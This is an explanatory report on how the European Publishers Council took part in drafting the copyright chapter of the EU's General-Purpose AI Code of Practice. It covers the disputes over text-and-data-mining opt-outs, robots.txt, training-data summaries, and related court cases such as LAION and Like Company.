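# The European Publishers Council and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

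## Who the EPC is and how the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025 at the European Commission's invitation, to spell out duties that the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, states only in general terms. The European Publishers Council (EPC), a lobby group of the heads of large European media companies, took part in the consultation on the Code's copyright chapter, objected to successive drafts and rejected the final version. It complained mainly that the Code gave too little force to publishers' refusals to let AI companies train on their work.

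### The EPC

The European Publishers Council (EPC) describes itself as a group of chairmen and chief executives of leading European media groups. It had 27 members in July 2025. Their companies publish newspapers, journals and books, broadcast on television and radio, and own databases, e-learning businesses and online marketplaces. The EPC says it is not a trade association. The News Media Coalition, another media organisation, calls it a "high-level lobby group" in its profile *European Publishers Council*. The EPC itself says it has "lobbied" on more than 250 legislative and other proposals since 1991, under six Commission presidents. It favours light-touch law and self-regulation for the press, and lists among its values the freedom to manage its members' intellectual property.

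The European Publishers Council's (EPC) commercial interests are clearest in *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Google's General Search and Search Advertising services* (2025), its comments to the UK's competition authority. The EPC complained that AI developers had trained their models on publishers' content without permission or payment, and that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, then kept readers from clicking through to the articles. It wanted the regulator to impose fair payment terms, with an arbitrator to step in where Google and a publisher could not agree.

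The EPC also said that Google used one crawler (the program that fetches web pages) for both ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocked it would lose its search traffic as well. A publisher in that position cannot credibly refuse access, so it has little to sell. This is why the seemingly technical question of how a website tells a machine to keep out mattered so much to a group of chief executives.

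### The opt-out and the AI Act

Developers copy enormous amounts of text and images to train a model, and copying a protected work normally requires the consent of the rightsholder (the author, publisher, performer or producer who owns the rights). EU law makes an exception for text and data mining (TDM), meaning automated analysis. The law firm Bristows explains the two parts of this exception in *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 4(1) of the 2019 Copyright Directive permits copying of lawfully accessible works for TDM. Article 4(3) withdraws that permission where the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner", which for online content includes machine-readable means.

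Such a rights reservation, or opt-out, does not stop mining for scientific research, but commercial developers must then obtain authorisation, for which a publisher can charge. Some rightsholders did not accept that the exception covered AI training at all. The European Writers' Council asked the AI Office, the Commission department that organised the drafting and supervises GPAI providers, to have the exception's scope clarified before a code was drafted.

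The meaning of "machine-readable" was also unsettled. The most common tool is robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. It works only if the crawler's operator cooperates, and Bristows calls it an "architectural courtesy". A publisher can also reserve its rights in ordinary language, for example in its terms of use. The Regional Court of Hamburg had recently suggested that this might count as machine-readable. Bristows was doubtful, because software that can process a sentence may still not identify exactly what it forbids.

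The AI Act built on this arrangement but did not settle the question. Foerg (2024), in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released*, quotes the two provisions that concern rightsholders. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a GPAI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires it to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, on a template from the AI Office. Publishers cannot see inside a training set, so without a useful summary they have little chance of noticing that a provider has ignored their opt-outs. Both duties took effect in August 2025, and a recital to the Act extends the copyright policy duty to models trained outside the EU.

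A provider can meet these duties without signing the Code, but signing gives it a recognised way to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes, according to the European Commission. According to the preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), adherence would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and the Code would not change copyright law. A signatory therefore gets no licence to anyone's work and no defence if a publisher sues. The Code mattered to publishers, who would never sign it, because the AI Office would judge signatories' copyright policies against it, and a weak measure in the Code could easily become the normal standard.

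### Who held the pen

Work on the Code began on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists rights holders among those invited to respond. On the same day, the AI Office invited organisations to apply by 25 August for a seat in the drafting process. Responses to the consultation were due by 18 September.

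Under the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), AI providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU to take part, and organisations of every kind had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of lobbyists. The EPC gives its registration number on its website. Those admitted formed a "plenary" that met only online. The consultation had brought in almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, give a higher figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round and attribute it to the Commission.

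The plenary split into four working groups. The first covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the most powerful models and the large-scale risks they might pose. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who drafted the Code. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, both law professors, were responsible for copyright.

A participant such as the EPC could join any working group, speak at its meetings, propose wording, and send written comments within two weeks of each meeting. The procedure gave it no vote on the text and no veto. The chairs were to "synthesise" what they received, and the AI Office promised only that the Code would reflect submissions "as far as possible" while implementing the law convincingly. With nearly a thousand participants, many of them flatly opposed to one another, this left the chairs a great deal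 of discretion. At the end, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, would assess whether the Code was adequate, and the Commission could then give it general validity across the EU.

Unlike publishers, AI providers met the chairs in separate workshops, the first of them on 23 October 2024, three weeks before there was a public draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained in advance that the discussions would follow Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not say who said it, and that other participants would receive only high-level minutes. The Commission justified the separate workshops by saying that the AI Act makes providers the main addressees of the Code. That is a fair reason, since a voluntary code is of little use if no provider will sign it. But the workshops let the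 companies under regulation argue their case directly to the drafters in every round, while rightsholders had the working-group meetings and a web form.

The experts produced three drafts and a final version. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 page on the process, lists the dates of the drafts, and the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the date of the final version.

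| Text | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none |

The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, so the final text was more than two months late. The AI Office itself wrote the template for the training-data summary, separately from the Code, and took comments on its preliminary ideas from the Code's participants until 31 January 2025.

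### The first draft

Most chapters of the first draft were "light in detail", as the chairs said, but the three measures on copyright were already fairly specific.

Under Measure 3, signatories would write a copyright policy covering the whole life of a model and make named parts of their organisation responsible for it. Before contracting for someone else's data set, they would carry out "reasonable" copyright checks, and the draft encouraged them to ask how the supplier had handled opt-outs. They would also take reasonable steps to prevent infringing output from products built on their models. One suggested step was to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it may reproduce it. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt from the duty on output.

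Measure 4 dealt with the limits of the TDM exception, and most of the later quarrel grew out of it. Signatories committed themselves to ensuring lawful access to protected content and to complying with opt-outs. The sub-measures then varied a good deal in strength:

- Signatories would use only crawlers that read and follow robots.txt.
- For other machine-readable opt-outs they would make "best efforts", in line with widely used industry standards.
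- Those with a search engine would take appropriate measures so that a robots.txt exclusion did not make a site harder to find.
- They would take "reasonable measures" to keep pirate sites out of their crawling, for instance by using the Commission's watch list.
- If the Commission invited them, they would discuss new opt-out standards with rightsholders (small companies could stay away).

Under the draft, AI companies that signed the Code would commit to honouring opt-outs made through robots.txt, but only to making an effort to honour those made in other machine-readable ways. A newspaper that opted out in its terms of use might not get even that, because the draft did not settle whether ordinary prose was machine-readable.

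Under Measure 5, on openness, signatories would publish the names of their crawlers and how they complied with opt-outs. The draft encouraged but did not require them to set up a contact point and a complaints procedure for rightsholders. Signatories would give records of data sources and licences to the AI Office on request, but not to publishers who might want to check them.

The working groups met from 18 to 21 November and the plenary on 22 November, all within the two weeks for written comments, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights and often opposes publishers, described the copyright discussion in *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. It reported that representatives of both rightsholders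 and civil society had criticised the emphasis on robots.txt, and it shared the criticism. Only whoever controls a website can edit the file, and often that is not the rightsholder. The file also addresses crawlers one by one, so a publisher cannot use it to opt out of all AI training at once. On the duty concerning output, some civil society groups instead joined AI providers in opposition, arguing that Article 53(1)(c) did not reach that far.

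### The EPC's contribution in 2024

COMMUNIA did not name the speakers, and it is unknown whether the EPC was among them. No public copy of an EPC submission has turned up, to the summer consultation or on the first draft. The European Writers' Council reported its response to the consultation. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' body, did the same in *The Alliance Files Comments on AI Code of Practice*, which backed strong measures to make developers respect opt-outs.

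For the first draft, the explanation may simply be confidentiality. The European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the survey through which participants commented, promised to keep responses confidential, though COMMUNIA published its own. The form also left little room for comment. Each organisation could submit one response, rating each measure on a four-step scale and explaining its views in boxes of at most 2,000 characters. The form excluded the training-data summary.

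The remaining evidence comes from the EPC's later statements. The European Publishers Council's *Standing Together for Fair AI* (2025), a notice of 27 January 2025 about a joint letter on the second draft, mentions "constructive participation during consultations on the First Draft", apparently by the whole coalition behind the letter. The EPC's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published in July, likewise refers to detailed, good-faith engagement by rightsholders in general. There is no particular reason to doubt either statement, but neither shows what the EPC asked for in 2024 or how much of it the chairs adopted.

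The nearest substitute is a proposal for "responsible crawlers" dated 27 November 2024, the day before comments on the first draft closed. The EPC later enclosed it with its comments to the UK competition authority. The proposal suggests including its standards in the Code, but nothing shows that the AI Office received it. It went well beyond the draft. Measure 5 had each company name its crawlers on its own website, whereas the EPC wanted a central public register, perhaps run by the Commission. Companies would have to keep a log of everything their crawlers accessed and respect websites' terms and conditions as well as robots.txt. They would also have to use separate crawlers for search and for training, so that publishers could block one without blocking the other, which the EPC believed Google's single crawler prevented. Finally, the EPC wanted any breach of these standards to count as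 copyright infringement. The chairs could not have granted this, because a voluntary code can describe how to comply with copyright law but cannot create a new kind of infringement.

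## The second draft and the letter of January 2025

The chairs published the second draft on 19 December 2024, five weeks after the first. In between, they had 354 written responses to consider. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they explained that they had mainly clarified the text and added detail, and that they might not yet have worked on the passages that were unchanged. The copyright part now consisted of one commitment with eleven measures. Each measure had one or more "key performance indicators" (KPIs), mostly documents by which a company could show that it had kept its promises.

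Some of the changes helped publishers. Companies that signed would have to name a contact point for rightsholders, which the first draft had only encouraged, and all but the small ones would have to accept complaints. They would also publish a summary of their copyright policy. But the text on search became weaker. The first draft had committed signatories with a search engine to keep sites that blocked their training crawlers easy to find, while the second only encouraged them to do so. The second draft also contained nothing like the central register or the separate crawlers that the EPC had proposed in November.

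### The appeal to Virkkunen

The copyright working group was to discuss the draft on 17 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). On 27 January the EPC and its allies wrote directly to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, bypassing the chairs.

The published *Right holders' joint letter on the Second Draft Code of Practice* (2025) lists 16 organisations: six from publishing and news, five from music, four from film and television, and one for picture agencies. Accounts at the time differed on the number. Kroet's Euronews article, *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*, gives 15. *Supporting Transparency and Copyright in AI* (2025), by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, mentions 14 signatories besides CEPIC, which also makes 15.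 News Media Europe's *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025) mentions 15 besides News Media Europe, which makes 16, as in the published list.

The coalition complained that the chairs had acknowledged its comments on the first draft and then ignored them. It wrote that it could not support a process that had moved the text "further away" from the objectives of the AI Act. It wanted a Code that would push developers into buying licences. Its objections concerned lawful access, bought-in datasets, small companies, the training-data summary and the preference for robots.txt over other opt-outs. The European Publishers Council's own summary of the letter covered all of these except the datasets.

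Meanwhile, AI companies were talking to the chairs individually. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows that Alexander Peukert, the co-chair responsible for copyright, discussed the second draft with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, among others, in January and February. Getty Images and the German news agency dpa also met him. The EPC is not on the list, which covers only Peukert's meetings and does not record who requested them.

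### Lawful access

The TDM exception applies only to works that are "lawfully accessible". Under Measure 2.4 of the second draft, signatories would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure that they had lawful access to protected content. The coalition objected that the directive requires lawful access itself, not just efforts to secure it. If a developer made reasonable efforts to avoid leaked material but still copied subscription newspaper articles that had leaked onto another website, it would have kept its promise under the Code, but the exception might still not cover the copies. The EPC called this a loophole. The first draft lends some support to the complaint, since it would have committed signatories to ensuring lawful access.

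COMMUNIA, the users' rights association, thought the same wording was too demanding. It wrote in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that a developer can arguably satisfy the directive by not using illegal means to access a work, whereas Measure 2.4 would add a duty to make sure that access is lawful. In its survey response, *WG 1* (2025), it added that this would raise the cost of compliance and could narrow the exception. It wanted the wording deleted, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "lawfully accessible" means. Unlike COMMUNIA, which feared that the Code would make the law too strict, News Media Europe feared that it would make the law too weak, but it also thought that courts should interpret terms such as "proportionate" and "best efforts".

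Technology associations also objected to the measure. According to Culture Action Europe's *The copyright trap*, they argued that the Code should clarify existing duties without reinterpreting EU law or adding to it. This is an opponent's paraphrase, as Culture Action Europe is a network of cultural organisations that sympathises with rightsholders. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), published the day the draft came out, the trade association CCIA Europe made a similar point, complaining of "far-reaching copyright measures" beyond the scope of the Act and warning that developers might not sign.

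These readings conflict less than they seem to. The coalition was right that "reasonable efforts" is a weaker condition for legal copying than the directive sets. But the phrase requires more of a company's staff than the directive does, because they would have to take active steps and, except in small companies, document them. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy, and a policy can only set out what people must do, so there was a case for the chairs' wording. Still, the chairs could have stated the legal condition first and the efforts second, which would have met most of the coalition's objection with little disadvantage to anyone. Officials involved in the drafting gave Euronews a more general defence, that the rules had to be abstract to work for everything from text to music.

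### The dataset with a warranty

Developers do not collect all their training data themselves. Imagine that a large AI company buys a private collection of a million news articles from a firm outside the EU, and that the seller warrants in the contract that it gathered everything legally. Under Measure 2.3 of the second draft, the buyer would have had to do the following:

1. Make reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances about the copyright status of the articles, lawful access to them, and compliance with the limits of exceptions such as the one for TDM.
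2. Make similar efforts to check whether those assurances were plausible.
3. If the assurances were insufficient, assess the collection from its description and from random samples.
4. Keep records of the assurances and of any assessment.

The draft expressly ruled out any commitment to check the collection work by work. The coalition mentioned only the first of these steps in the joint letter. It feared that developers would be "wrongly exonerated from copyright liability" because of "flimsy warranties" from sellers in countries where EU rules are hard to enforce. A newspaper that found its articles in the collection would then have no effective remedy, because the buyer could rely on the warranty and the seller would be out of reach.

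The letter made the measure sound weaker than it was, but the checks had large gaps. A buyer who found the seller's assurances plausible never had to open the collection, and the draft set no minimum sample size for buyers who did. If 1,000 of the million articles came from one newspaper that had opted out, a random sample of 500 would miss that newspaper about six times in ten. Even if one of its articles turned up, the buyer probably could not tell from the text alone whether the publisher had reserved its rights when the seller copied the article.

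The fear about liability is harder to defend. Like the first draft, the second left copyright law as it was. Its recitals stated that the Code was "without prejudice" to that law, and that signatories recognised that any use of protected content needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. Peukert's slides for a lecture in Tokyo, *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union* (2026), stress that copyright law and the duties in Article 53 are separate. He drafted the text and so is defending his own work, but the recitals support this distinction. In the example, the warranty might let the buyer claim its losses back from the seller, but it would not make an infringing copy legal. At most, the buyer could hope that a court would take its documented checks as a sign of good faith.

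The coalition did not mention a better reason to worry about the example, which is that EU copyright law is territorial. As Peukert explains, it applies to copying in the EU, and it is an open question whether it also covers training elsewhere when the finished model is sold in Europe. If the seller gathered the articles outside the EU and the buyer trained its model there too, a publisher might have no claim under EU copyright law for the Code to weaken. The AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy would still apply, so the Code's standard of checking could matter a great deal for such models, even though it does not affect liability.

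Technology associations opposed any duty to assess other people's datasets. In its response to the first draft, the software industry group BSA (2024) had asked for copyright compliance to cover only training data under the developer's control. COMMUNIA welcomed the separate treatment of private and public datasets because the developer alone would now have to assess the public ones.

### Small companies

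Seven of the sixteen KPIs on copyright did not apply to small and medium-sized enterprises. These companies would not have to document how they ensured lawful access, how they assessed datasets or which pirate sites they avoided. They would not have to accept complaints from rightsholders either, and their efforts to honour opt-outs other than robots.txt could be proportionate to their size.

The coalition replied that SMEs "do not enjoy derogations from copyright law" and that the Code should not imply otherwise. It conceded that a company's size could affect how it met its obligations, but said size could not excuse it from them altogether, for instance from having a copyright policy. The draft would not have excused SMEs altogether, since they would still have had to write a policy, publish a summary of it and carry out nearly all the measures. The AI Act also calls for simplified compliance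 for SMEs, "without prejudice to Union copyright law". In its summary the EPC added that lighter rules would unfairly disadvantage "larger players", a surprising concern given that the publishers' main dispute was with the largest developers.

The coalition had a stronger argument about checking compliance. According to Culture Action Europe, the AI Office replied that the obligations applied to everyone and that SMEs were exempt only from the KPIs. But companies were meant to use the KPIs to show that they had met their obligations, and rightsholders said that many of the firms most active in large-scale scraping were SMEs. Without records, the AI Office would have had little evidence of whether those firms complied. CCIA Europe also objected to separate rules for small and large developers across the Code, arguing that EU lawmakers had rejected the idea when they negotiated the Act.

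### The training-data summary

The coalition's last objection concerned the AI Office's template for summarising training data, which every GPAI provider must use whether or not it signs the Code. The AI Office had presented its plans to the copyright working group on 17 January, ten days before the letter. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), report that in the 2024 consultation rightsholders and NGOs wanted developers to disclose every work they had used, while developers opposed naming individual works or web addresses, or giving the exact mix of their data. The AI Office wanted developers to disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

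Under the proposal for the training-data summary, developers would name their largest datasets and the websites they had scraped most. The coalition wrote that rightsholders would not be able to tell from this whether a developer had used their work. It also claimed that under the AI Act the summary "must enable" them to enforce their rights, which overstates the law. The relevant recital describes a summary that would "facilitate" enforcement and be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

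The Commission published the final version of the template on 24 July 2025, after comments from 111 organisations. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) rejects a list of individual works because the Act requires only a summary. Some other details changed after January, and more of the changes favoured developers than publishers.

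| | January 2025 plan | July 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in this category | Those above 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text |
| Unlicensed private datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in this category | The main ones, and only if publicly known |
| Scraped websites to name | Top 10% of domain names for each type of data | Top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
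| The same for SMEs | Top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, unless the model poses systemic risk | Top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower |
| Amount of training data | Overall size for each type | One of three very broad ranges for each type |

A large newspaper may well find its website among the top 10%, but the list doesn't show which of its articles the developer used, and a small magazine may not appear at all. The list also leaves out ready-made public datasets, which developers report separately. A publisher whose articles reached the model through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, might see only the archive's name. The company that bought a million articles with a warranty would have to name the collection only if its existence was already public. Under the January plan, it would have had to name the collection if it was large enough.

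For websites not on the list, the European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office can fine a company for a deficient summary, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), expected rightsholders to worry that they still could not tell whether a developer had used their works. The coalition's criticism of the January plan on this point also applies to the final template.

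Few summaries appeared in the first months. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025, and the AI Office was to start enforcing the duty only in August 2026. But many of the large companies had released updated models since August 2025. The European Parliament has since proposed a stronger remedy in a 2026 resolution, which Peukert quotes. If a developer is not completely transparent about its training data, the law would presume that it used the work in question unless the developer proves otherwise.

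## The third draft and the EPC's call to reject it

The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025. In a short introduction in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard presented the copyright section as simpler and clearer than the earlier versions. The chairs had cut the number of measures from eleven to six and removed the sixteen performance indicators, although they moved a few of the indicators' requirements into the measures.

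| | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Publish a summary | Publishing a summary only encouraged |
| Lawful access | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | When crawling, no bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers; reasonable efforts to avoid officially recognised pirate sites |
| Datasets from others | Seek assurances about copyright, check that they are plausible, take samples if they are insufficient | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that gathered the data followed robots.txt |
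| Complaints from rightsholders | Small companies exempt | All signatories accept them |

The change to complaints was a gain for publishers, who had objected in January to the exemptions for small companies. Under a recital, compliance was still supposed to be proportionate to a company's size. Most of the other changes went against publishers.

The chairs replaced a vague promise on lawful access with two specific ones. The first, a ban on bypassing paywalls, is firm and fairly easy to check. The second, about pirate sites, covers only those that a court or public authority in the European Economic Area has recognised as such. Neither would stop a crawler from copying a subscription article that someone had pasted into an ordinary web forum, so the coalition's complaint about leaked articles still applied.

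The third draft made the rules on other people's datasets much weaker. The imaginary company that buys a million news articles would no longer have to ask about their copyright status or examine a sample. It would only have to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the seller's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by checking the seller's website. The draft contained no instructions for what the buyer should do if the crawlers had not followed it.

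The chairs kept two levels of commitment on opt-outs. Signatories would commit without qualification to using crawlers that follow robots.txt. They would make only "best efforts" to honour other machine-readable protocols, and only if these had come out of a cross-industry standards process or been generally agreed in EU-level talks. Those talks had not yet taken place in March 2025, so the second commitment required little of signatories at that point.

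### "A Compliance Illusion"

The EPC published its reply on 28 March, two days before comments closed. *EPC submits its response to the Third Draft of the AI Code* (European Publishers Council, 2025), subtitled "A Compliance Illusion", rejects the draft outright. In it, the EPC complained that the drafters had ignored reasonable suggestions from across the creative industries. The EPC also co-signed a separate joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders.

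The EPC's first charge, that the draft reduced copyright compliance to "reasonable efforts", is only partly true. The draft uses that phrase for pirate sites, other people's datasets and the risk that a model memorises protected texts and keeps reproducing them, but not for paywalls or robots.txt, the two barriers a newspaper's website is most likely to have.

The EPC had a stronger case when it complained that the draft concentrated on web crawling and ignored other ways of collecting data. Both promises on lawful access apply only to crawlers. A developer that downloaded a library of pirated books through a file-sharing network would break neither, though it would still have made a general promise to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The EPC argued that this gap was dangerous for AI companies too, because it left developers and the firms that build products on their models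 open to legal claims.

It also accused the drafters of limiting transparency "under the guise of trade secrets". The copyright section does not mention trade secrets, so the complaint was probably about another part of the Code or the AI Office's plan for the training-data summary. The EPC reasoned that the unauthorised use of someone else's content cannot be confidential business information. But a developer that relies on the TDM exception uses content legally without authorisation, and its choice and mix of sources may be valuable to a competitor. The EPC's claim that the draft required no transparency about how companies respected opt-outs was also too strong, because signatories would take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders find out which crawlers they used and how they handled reservations. Publishers had, however, lost the guaranteed summary of each company's whole copyright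 policy.

Finally, the EPC wanted "meaningful obligations" to obtain permission from rightsholders, including through the collecting societies that license works on behalf of many owners. It wrote that without them, publishers would have to rely on technical barriers and lawsuits. A voluntary code could hardly make companies buy licences for copying that the law already allows. But a commercial developer already needs permission where a publisher has validly opted out, and the chairs could have written that into the measures. Instead, they dropped the second draft's recital on the need for permission. The third draft mentions licences mainly to state that it does not affect them.

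### What a robots.txt file can do

The EPC called robots.txt "unfit for purpose", and a short example helps to show why. Suppose that a newspaper puts this file on its website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, and CCBot gathers pages for Common Crawl. A crawler that follows the protocol fetches this file first and searches it for its own name. If the name is there, the crawler follows the lines beneath it, where a single slash means the whole site. Otherwise, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. The file therefore disallows the whole site for GPTBot and CCBot, and only the archive for all other crawlers.

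A new AI company that starts crawling tomorrow may therefore copy all of the newspaper's current articles until the newspaper learns the crawler's name and adds it to the file. The newspaper could instead block all crawlers except those it lists, but then it would disappear from any search engine it forgot to list. In either case, the file can name only crawlers and pages, not purposes, so it could not solve the EPC's problem with Google's single crawler.

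The file also applies only to the website that hosts it. When a news agency's report appears on fifty newspaper sites, each site's operator uses its own file to state which crawlers may copy the report, and the agency controls none of those files. A crawler that finds a pirated copy on another site will check that site's file, which the pirate controls.

The obvious fix would be to let robots.txt specify the purposes for which content may be used. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard, has a working group on this. According to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, whose author helps edit the group's draft vocabulary, the work had largely stalled by December 2025. The draft then defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus. In September 2025 the internet infrastructure company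 Cloudflare launched an extension of robots.txt with separate signals for training, for use as input to an AI system and for search. In December a group supported mainly by American online publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which directs crawlers to a file of licence terms and prices. Under the third draft, signatories would not have had to make any effort to follow such signals until there was wider agreement on them.

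Even a perfect vocabulary would work only if crawlers obeyed it. The EPC wrote that AI bots bypassing robots.txt had grown by over 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and that unidentified bots were scraping sites about as much as identified AI bots were. It referred readers to a report by TollBit, presumably the source of these figures. TollBit sells publishers tools for monitoring AI crawlers and charging them for access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The growth rate also shows little about how common the behaviour is without a starting level. The share of visits that ignored the file would grow by 40% if it rose from 5% to 7%, or from 50% to 70%.

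The figures also support the EPC's case against the draft less than the EPC supposed. If crawlers often ignore a voluntary protocol, that is a good reason to have AI companies commit to following it, as the draft did. The unidentified bots are a harder problem, because a crawler that hides its name can ignore the file without anyone knowing whom to blame, and the Code could not help much if the crawler's operator had never signed it.

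### Opting out in ordinary words

The EPC's other complaint about opt-outs was that the draft refused "to recognise natural language reservations". This was not quite accurate. The draft left rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any appropriate manner, so a sentence in a newspaper's terms of use kept whatever legal force it already had. But the draft did not specifically commit signatories to look for reservations outside the recognised protocols.

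A sentence such as "Nobody may use our articles to train AI" helps a publisher because it covers every crawler, including future ones, and specifies which use is forbidden. If it appears at the foot of an article, it may also remain when another site republishes the text. But it may not count as machine-readable, and German law goes further than the directive by requiring reservations for online works to be machine-readable. The best-known case on what "machine-readable" means is a German dispute about a photograph.

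LAION, a non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which developers can use to train image generators. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's press release, describes how LAION took web addresses from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images and had software check whether each description matched its picture. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a stock agency's preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", and Kneschke sued LAION.

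The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024 because LAION was doing scientific research, to which opt-outs do not apply. The court did not need to decide whether the agency's sentence was machine-readable, but suggested that it was. Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg* describes this as a generous approach. The EPC could cite that remark in its response six months later, but no German court had yet decided a case on that basis.

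The Hamburg appeal court rejected Kneschke's claim again on 10 December 2025, and this time it decided the point. The first part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that the court required software to be able to interpret the text of a reservation, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the protected content alone. The court judged this by the technology available when the copying took place in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do it then.

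So the EPC's claim failed for 2021, but the court's reasoning could help publishers whose articles developers copied later, because language models that can understand a website's terms have been widely available for several years. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result on similar facts from 2025, and Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* considers the question open for future cases. Freshfields also notes that a reservation can cover text and data mining without naming it, although courts may become stricter about this.

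LAION argued that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without any risk of error. That higher standard seems too strict, since lawyers cannot always do this either. But the agency's wording shows that LAION's worry about errors is reasonable. Taken literally, a ban on all "bots" would shut out search engines, which a company that sells pictures online presumably wants to visit. A program would have to guess what the agency meant to apply the ban sensibly. A plain sentence about AI training leaves much less to guess, and a developer could have a language model read each website's terms once instead of checking every article. The EPC's position is therefore more convincing for clear, easily found reservations than for natural language in general.

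Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a prohibition in a website's publicly accessible data policy. Neither case concerned AI training.

Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy for copyright purposes, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Koch added that the judges must refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, thought they were about to do so, including on machine-readable opt-outs. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date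 of the decision. The decision may not settle much for publishers, because if the judges accept that LAION was doing research, Kneschke will lose whether or not the agency's opt-out was valid.

### The opinion in Like Company

A case about AI and press publishers has already reached the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. The company's main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini had summarised it for a user and invented several details. The company also claimed that Google had trained its models on the portals' articles, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the TDM exception permits such training.

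Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges on the case, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises it. Szpunar considered the questions on training hypothetical, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles. He still answered them, concluding that, as a rule, the TDM exception permits developers to train language models on protected works. The opinion does not bind the Court, and in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) he warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. The judges were still deliberating in early December 2026.

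If they agree with Szpunar, rightsholders will lose the argument that the exception does not cover AI training at all. Opting out would then be a publisher's main legal way to refuse, so the dispute over which opt-outs count would matter even more. According to the summary in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), training on news is generally allowed "unless publishers opt out".

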